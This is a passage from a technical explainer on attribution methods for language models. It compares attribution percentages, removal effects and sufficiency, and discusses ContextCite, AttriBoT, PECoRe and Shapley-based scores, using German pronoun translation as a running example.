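It is also unclear how far rankings of methods apply outside the conditions in which researchers tested them. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to explain errors by Qwen3 models, including errors on tasks with an average input of 12,374 tokens. They found the scores informative for some errors but not for others. The verb test used short inputs and covered only correct predictions, so it can't show whether AttnLRP misrepresented the model in the uninformative cases.

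### What agreement between methods shows

If two methods make different simplifications and still give similar percentages, the result is less likely to come from either simplification. Kamp and colleagues made this argument in 2024, comparing agreement between methods to replicating a scientific result by different means. Their later experiment with meaningless sequences gives the argument some support. For all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it favoured was also the most biased towards particular positions. The same was true for types of token in four of the six combinations.

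But methods with a common design can share an error. ALTI-Logit and LRP gave the subject 34.2% and 36.7% in GPT-2 small. Both treat attention weights as fixed, so their agreement can't show whether that simplification matters. AttnLRP or input erasure would be a more independent check.

Two methods can also agree just because both give percentages near the chance level. In GPT-2 small, the two closest figures in the table are 15.2% for gradient × input and 15.1% for random scores. In the large language models Mohammed and Niculae tested, ALTI-Logit and input erasure both gave the antecedent a percentage close to its length baseline, so two methods whose scores were unrelated to the antecedent could have agreed just as well.

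Two methods can give the same average percentage and still disagree about individual predictions. If one method gives the antecedent 10% in one sentence and 50% in another, and a second method gives it 50% and 10%, both average 30%. Researchers can check for this by correlating the two methods' percentages across sentences.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control when they train a model. If developers train a model to make the methods agree, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

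Two methods can give different percentages and both be correct. ALTI-Logit and LRP, for example, divide up different parts of the logit.

### Reporting a range

A study can report the lowest and highest percentages from several methods, but the range means little unless the prediction, foil, subset, denominator and treatment of negative scores all stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the choice of prediction and the choice of unit, such as tokens or sentences, among the specific difficulties of explaining large language models. If either changes along with the method, we can't tell which change caused the difference.

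It is best to choose the methods before seeing the results, include methods that make different simplifications, and report each result separately. For Llama 3.2 1B, a report could state that the subject received 22% with LRP, 29% with ALTI-Logit and 39% with AttnLRP, compared with 13% for random scores. Reporting only the three methods' average, 30%, would hide the disagreement.

The range reflects differences between methods, so it is not a confidence interval. Each mean covers about 27,000 sentences in which Llama 3.2 1B chose the right verb form. If the percentages had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each mean would be 0.15 points, while LRP and AttnLRP differ by almost 17. Adding more sentences would shrink the standard error but not the gap. Neither the standard error nor the gap includes the variation from retraining the model from a different random starting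 point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats how to include that uncertainty as an open question.

Researchers comparing models should calculate the difference with each method and check whether it always has the same sign. All five methods gave the subject a larger share in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small, so that result doesn't depend on which of them we choose. Between the two Llama models, three methods gave the smaller model the higher percentage and two gave it to the larger one.

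## Does a high percentage mean that the prediction depends on those tokens?

A high percentage alone does not show that the prediction depends on those tokens. Removing them may leave the prediction unchanged, while removing tokens with a percentage of zero can change it completely. To find out whether the prediction of a pronoun depends on its antecedent, for example, researchers have to change the input and run the model again.

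### Share, removal effect and sufficiency

Take the logit of *sie* minus the logit of *er*, and call it the model's preference for *sie*. For any subset S of the context, we can measure:

- its share, AP(S)
- its removal effect, which is the preference with the whole input minus the preference without S
- its sufficiency, which is the preference with S as the only context minus the preference with no context

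The current sentence and the translation so far stay in the input throughout, because without them the model has nothing to translate.

The share comes from attribution scores, while the removal effect and the sufficiency come from running the model on different inputs. These last two can also differ from each other. Suppose the preference for *sie* is 3.0 with the full context, 0 with no context, 2.8 with only the antecedent and 2.9 with everything except the antecedent. The antecedent's sufficiency is 2.8, but its removal effect is only 0.1, because the rest of the context produces almost the same preference without it.

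### Why single-token scores can miss a group's effect

In document translation, the context usually contains the antecedent twice, once in each language. Suppose that "bat" and *Fledermaus* together raise the preference for *sie* by 2. Either word alone may be enough, because each identifies the animal as a bat. Or both may be necessary, for example because the model looks up the gender of *Fledermaus* only after matching it to "bat".

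| | Either word is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Preference with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Preference with one word | 2 | 0 |
| Preference with both words | 2 | 2 |
| Erasure score of each word | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of the two erasure scores | 0 | 4 |
| Effect of removing both words | 2 | 2 |

If either word alone is enough, erasing one changes nothing, so both words score 0. If the model needs both, erasing either one removes the whole effect, so the sum counts the effect twice. If the rest of the input has a total score of 1, the antecedent's attribution percentage is 0% in the left column and 80% in the right, although removing the whole antecedent has the same effect in both.

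A researcher can avoid this by erasing both words at once and giving the pair a single score. The pair then scores 2 in both columns, and its percentage is 67%. But the rest of the input may also contain repeated or interlocking words, so the researcher has to decide how to group those.

### How Shapley values divide joint effects

Shapley values, which the studies of images and text use, avoid both the missing effect and the double counting by averaging a token's effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. In the left column of the table, "bat" adds 2 when it is the only word and 0 when *Fledermaus* is already there, so its value is 1. In the right column, it adds 0 on its own and 2 when *Fledermaus* is already there, so its value is also 1. In both columns, the two words' values add up to 2, the correct effect of removing both. But because the values are the same in two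 opposite situations, we can't tell from them whether losing one word would matter.

With more than two tokens, Shapley values can also misstate the effect of removing a group. Suppose the article *eine* gives the model a third clue that the noun is feminine, and the three words together raise the preference for *sie* by 2. Each word has a Shapley value of 2/3 whether any one of them is enough or the model needs all three, so "bat" and *Fledermaus* are together assigned 67% of the effect. But removing the pair changes nothing if any one word is enough, because *eine* is still there, and it removes the whole effect if the model needs all three. The Shapley values of all the tokens always add up to the effect of removing them all, but this isn't guaranteed for smaller groups.

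*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for a simpler predictor, because computing them exactly for the language model would take a lot of computation. It stores a vector for the text before each context token. To predict a word in the model's answer, it finds the stored vectors most similar to the one for the text before that word, and the tokens that followed those stored texts vote on the word. A context token gets a high Shapley value if adding it often makes the vote pick the word in the answer. These values are exact for the voting procedure, but the language model may have arrived at the word in another way.

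### Formal limits

Other scoring rules can't solve the problem completely. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines how well any set of single-feature scores could predict the effect of removing each possible subset of features. The paper studies models that predict by adding up contributions from parts of the input, but the same arithmetic applies to token scores.

One of their test functions outputs 1 if all its features are present and 0 otherwise. With two features, removing one or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. If each feature gets a score of 1, the scores match the effect of removing either feature alone, but they add up to 2 for the pair, which is 1 too high. If each gets 0.5, the sum is correct, but each score is 0.5 too low for removing that feature alone. The total error is 1 in both cases, and no other pair of scores has a lower total error.

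You et al. calculated lower bounds on this total for 2 to 20 features, which closely followed an exponential curve. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues, but have not proved it. Much of the growth comes from the increasing number of subsets. At 20 features, the fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 across roughly a million subsets. The average error is therefore about 0.18 for removals that actually lower the output by 1. This is substantial, but such scores would still give a rough idea of the effect.

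They also proved that scores for groups of features can remove the error altogether for any polynomial, with at most one group for each set of features that the polynomial multiplies together. Writing 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is missing, the case where either word is enough is

preference for *sie* = 2 × "bat" + 2 × *Fledermaus* − 2 × "bat" × *Fledermaus*

This gives "bat" a score of 2, *Fledermaus* a score of 2 and the pair a score of −2. Removing "bat" takes away its own 2 and the pair's −2, which correctly predicts no change. Removing both words takes away all three scores, which correctly predicts a total effect of 2.

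The pair's −2 belongs to neither word, so we need a rule for dividing it before we can give "bat" a percentage. Shapley values split it equally, which gives each word 2 − 1 = 1, but this again loses the information about the joint effect. We also need to know which groups to score. You et al. train a network to find up to 20 groups for each input, because there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

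The lower bounds apply to particular polynomials whose inputs are 0 or 1, and they count every subset equally. But a researcher may care about only a few subsets, such as the antecedent and some comparison nouns, and single-token scores might predict those well.

#### Scores that add up to the output

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing when we use them to infer how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline. A method is linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the two models' scores.

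This can happen in a model with one numerical input. Suppose the output is 3 at the actual input and 0 at the baseline. A complete method must give the input a score of 3, whether the output is rising or falling at that point. Using the score to predict whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output is therefore no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that inputs are continuous, that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include very different behaviour near the input. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. The theorem doesn't show that percentages are useless for predicting removals, because removing a noun from a text is not a small change to a continuous input. It also doesn't directly cover ALTI-Logit or input erasure, whose scores aren't complete. It does show that scores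 can add up perfectly and still give no information about a particular question. The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it, which can work better than more complex attribution methods.

Repeated evidence also causes problems for rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry largely the same information. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. When two features are collinear, chance decides which one ranks higher. Percentages can partly avoid this problem because a researcher can put "bat" and *Fledermaus* in one subset instead of ranking them against each other.

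### ContextCite fits a model to random removals

If the question is what happens when part of the context is missing, we can build the scores from such cases. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for documents in a prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, each with a probability of one half, and record the probability *p* that the model gives its original answer. Repeat this 32 times or more.
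3. Convert each probability to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these values from which sentences were present. Its weights are the attribution scores.

The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, which is also why 32 removals can be enough for a context with many more than 32 sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, only two of the context's 98 sentences mattered much. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each separately, so single-sentence scores described this case well.

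Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge the scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop measures the effect of removing the k sentences with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log(probability of the answer with the full context) − log(probability without those k sentences)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well sums of attribution scores predict the order of the model's probabilities when sentences are removed. The researcher removes several random sets of sentences, one set at a time. For each removal, the researcher adds up the scores of the remaining sentences and records the actual probability of the answer. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, so it is 1 if both put the removals in the same order. Suppose the sums for three removals are 5, 3 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.12 and 0.10. The LDS is 1, even though the probability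 falls by 0.78 when the sum drops from 5 to 3 and by only 0.02 when it drops from 3 to 1.

They tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries, using Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 removals, it consistently matched or outperformed attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Average attention did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

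#### Where a linear fit fails

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the method will fail when many sentences contain the same information, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose ten sentences each state the answer, and any one is enough. Adding one of them makes a difference only if the other nine are missing, which happens in one of every 512 combinations. An ordinary linear fit to all the combinations would therefore give each sentence 1/512 of the full effect. The ten weights would add up to only 2% of it, even though removing all ten sentences would produce the full effect. With only 32 random removals, there is a 97% chance that no run removes all ten, so the data would probably not show the effect. Shapley values would do better, because they would give each sentence a tenth of the effect.

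Single words may be harder to score than whole sentences, and attribution percentages for antecedents are usually about single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried their method on words, and they suggest that the linear model may have been less accurate there because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

### AttriBoT makes leave-one-out scores cheaper

The simplest removal score is the effect of leaving out one sentence or paragraph at a time. This is input erasure with larger units. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts that can make it more than 300 times faster:

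- They reuse stored calculations for all the text before the removed sentence. In theory this halves the work. In practice it made the computation about 1.6 times faster.
- They first remove whole paragraphs, then score individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
- They compute the scores with a smaller model of the same family. For answers written by Llama 3.1 70B, the scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own scores. With 1 billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.88.

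The paragraph shortcut assumes that the effects of removing each sentence separately add up to roughly the effect of removing the whole paragraph. Liu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the summed sentence scores and the effect of removing the paragraph. This is good evidence that the missing effects and double counting described above don't always occur in practice.

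But HotpotQA may be a favourable case. The facts that a model has to combine are typically in different paragraphs, so most of their joint effects would not show up in a comparison within paragraphs. Most paragraphs are also irrelevant to the question, and a method can get a high correlation partly by scoring all of them close to zero. A correlation near 1 also doesn't mean that the two quantities are equal, since the correlation would be perfect even if the sum were always twice the paragraph's effect.

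### PECoRe compares predictions with and without context

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) compared an attribution percentage directly with the effect of removing the context. Its method, PECoRe, first has a model translate a sentence with its context. It then removes the context, force-decodes the same translation, and compares the predictions for each word. Words whose predictions change a lot are context-sensitive. PECoRe then uses attribution to find which context words were responsible.

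For the first step, they tried several measures of change. One was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of all possible next words differ between the two runs. Another was the context's share of the total attribution, which is an attribution percentage with the whole context as the chosen inputs. They computed this share from the gradient norm of the difference between a word's probability with and without context.

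Sarti and colleagues tested these measures on English–French translations in which people had marked the context-sensitive words. They used 250 examples from subtitles and 400 handwritten ones, covering pronouns and words with more than one translation. They flagged a word when its value on a measure was more than one standard deviation above the sentence's average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence and simple probability ratios found the marked words fairly well when the translation actually depended on the context, but the attribution share did poorly. They conclude that total reliance on context can't reliably predict which words are sensitive to it.

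This is the most direct evidence against taking a high context percentage to mean that the prediction depends on the context, though it concerns only one attribution method. Gradient norms ignore whether a token supports or opposes a prediction, and a measure that keeps the sign might have done better. The annotators also marked only particular kinds of context-dependent words, so some words counted as errors did depend on the context. But that would have affected all the measures, so it doesn't explain why the share did worse than the others.

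PECoRe also shows that depending on the context doesn't always help. In one text, a mob of market women forces a king and "Madam Elizabeth" back to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back". Without context, the model correctly translated "they" as *ils*, the masculine pronoun that French uses for a mixed group. With context, it used the feminine *elles*, and PECoRe traced this to the market women.

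### When the model already knows what the context says

Sarti and colleagues also counted how often their translation models needed the context to get a word right. For the largest of their bilingual models, after training with context, the results were:

| Examples | Right with context | Right only with context |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in subtitles | 83% | 58% |
| Pronouns in handwritten sentences | 68% | 31% |
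| Ambiguous words in handwritten sentences | 38% | 10% |

In the subtitles, 83 of every hundred translations were correct with context, and 25 of those 83 were also correct without it. Among the ambiguous words, this was true of 28 out of 38. In such cases the right word often matched the model's default, such as a masculine pronoun or a word's most common meaning. The context could therefore have a high percentage without changing the word the model chose.

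The facts that language models learn during training give them a much larger set of defaults. If a document in the prompt states a fact the model learned in training, removing the document may not change the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each paired with six relevant passages. Three of the passages came from texts on which they later fine-tuned the models, and three from texts they left out of the fine-tuning.

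Before fine-tuning, they measured sufficiency and removal effects separately, using the accuracy of the answers. They selected the k passages with the highest attribution scores and calculated

sufficiency = (accuracy with only those passages − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

necessity = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without those passages) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

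These results are for Qwen3 32B, the largest of the three models. The TracLLM method combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts.

| Method | Sufficiency, top passage | Necessity, top passage | Sufficiency, top three | Necessity, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
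| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The passage that ContextCite ranked highest provided 57% of the benefit of the full context on its own, but removing it reduced the benefit by only 7%. All six passages were relevant to the same question, so the others could often replace it. The three passages that TracLLM ranked highest worked as well on their own as the full context, yet the model kept more than half of the benefit without them.

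Trinh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and computed the scores again. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the answer's probability, shifted lower. The passages were also ranked differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the model and method. With six passages, two unrelated rankings would score about 0.3, so the lowest results were close to chance. A comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated texts would show how much of these changes came from the new knowledge and how much from noise in the scores.

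They also tested whether the scores could identify passages from the training texts. No method classified more than 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score could therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned the information in it during training.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should credit a passage for supporting the answer even if the model already knows the information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to find the sentences that caused an answer, not every sentence that supports it. If the model would have given the same answer without a passage, a low score is correct for their purpose. A study that reports a percentage should state whether it measures support or causation.

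The common tests of attribution can't answer this question, because they also measure the effect of removing text. Trinh and colleagues note that two of them, the top-k drop and the LDS, tend to favour methods that do the same. On the three datasets from the original ContextCite study, with Llama 3 8B, ContextCite had an LDS of 0.87 to 0.97, compared with 0.12 to 0.39 for TokenShapley. ContextCite therefore predicts the effect of removals much better, but the scores don't show which method better describes how the model used the text.

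### The case for a share without a removal effect

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* defines tokens as influencing an answer if removing them would substantially change it. By that definition, a high score is wrong if removing the tokens has no effect. There are two good reasons not to accept the definition for every purpose.

Removing tokens can change more than we intend. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If we remove the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John, and the model's answer may change for that reason. A large removal effect can therefore come from changing the meaning of the remaining text rather than from losing evidence.

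The other reason is that removing a token tests a different run of the model. Suppose that "bat" and *Fledermaus* each provide enough evidence for *sie*, and the model uses both. If we erase "bat", the model can still get all the evidence from *Fledermaus*, so the prediction doesn't change even though the model used "bat" in the original run. ALTI-Logit and relevance propagation divide up the calculation from the original run, so they can give both words a share.

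This defence works only if the method describes that calculation accurately, despite simplifications such as treating attention weights as constant. Even an accurate share would not support the claim that the model needed the antecedent or would have chosen another pronoun without it.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. TowerInstruct and EuroLLM had the smallest antecedent percentages but lost the most accuracy with perturbed context.

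Removal can also miss an indirect effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," in which the year of birth comes from the context. Once the model has written the first sentence, it can work out the age from that sentence, so removing the context may hardly affect the second. Force-decoding a translation creates the same problem if the words before the pronoun already reveal the gender.

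### Testing the percentage and the removal effect together

Since each measurement can mislead, the best approach is to make both on the same sentences. After computing the antecedent's percentage, the researcher runs the model with the full context, with no context, with only the antecedent as context, and with everything except the antecedent. All mentions of the antecedent have to go at once, in both languages. The preference for *sie* in these four runs separates cases that a percentage alone can't tell apart:

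| No context | Only the antecedent | All but the antecedent | Full context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | The model depends on the antecedent |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Other words provide the same evidence |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | The model prefers *sie* anyway |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | The model needs the antecedent and other words together |

The next step is to repeat the removal with randomly chosen matched nouns, as in the earlier comparison of percentages. This shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text. Here are some invented averages over many sentences:

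| | Antecedent | Matched nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution percentage | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Fall in the preference for *sie* after removal | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The percentages are close, but removing the antecedent has five times the effect of the other removal. The extra drop of 1.2 cuts the odds of *sie* over *er* by a factor of about 3.3. If both removals lowered the preference by 0.3, the antecedent would still have a slightly higher percentage, but removing it would affect the pronoun no more than the other removal.

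Replacing the nouns is another check, because the text remains normal. If "bat" and *Fledermaus* become "cat" and *Katze*, which is also feminine, the model should still prefer *sie*. If they become "dog" and *Hund*, which is masculine, it should switch to *er*. If both replacements lower the preference for *sie* equally, the model is probably reacting to the change of noun rather than to the noun's gender.

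To test the percentage itself, the researcher can take the antecedent's percentage in each sentence and subtract the average percentage of the matched nouns, then do the same with the removal effects. If percentages indicate dependence, sentences with a larger difference in percentage should tend to have a larger difference in effect. With ten matched subsets per sentence, the test takes 14 runs of the model (the four runs plus ten extra removals), far fewer than erasing every token of a long input in turn. The researcher should report results separately for sentences in which other words provide the same evidence, because even a perfect description of the model's calculation would not predict the removal effect there.
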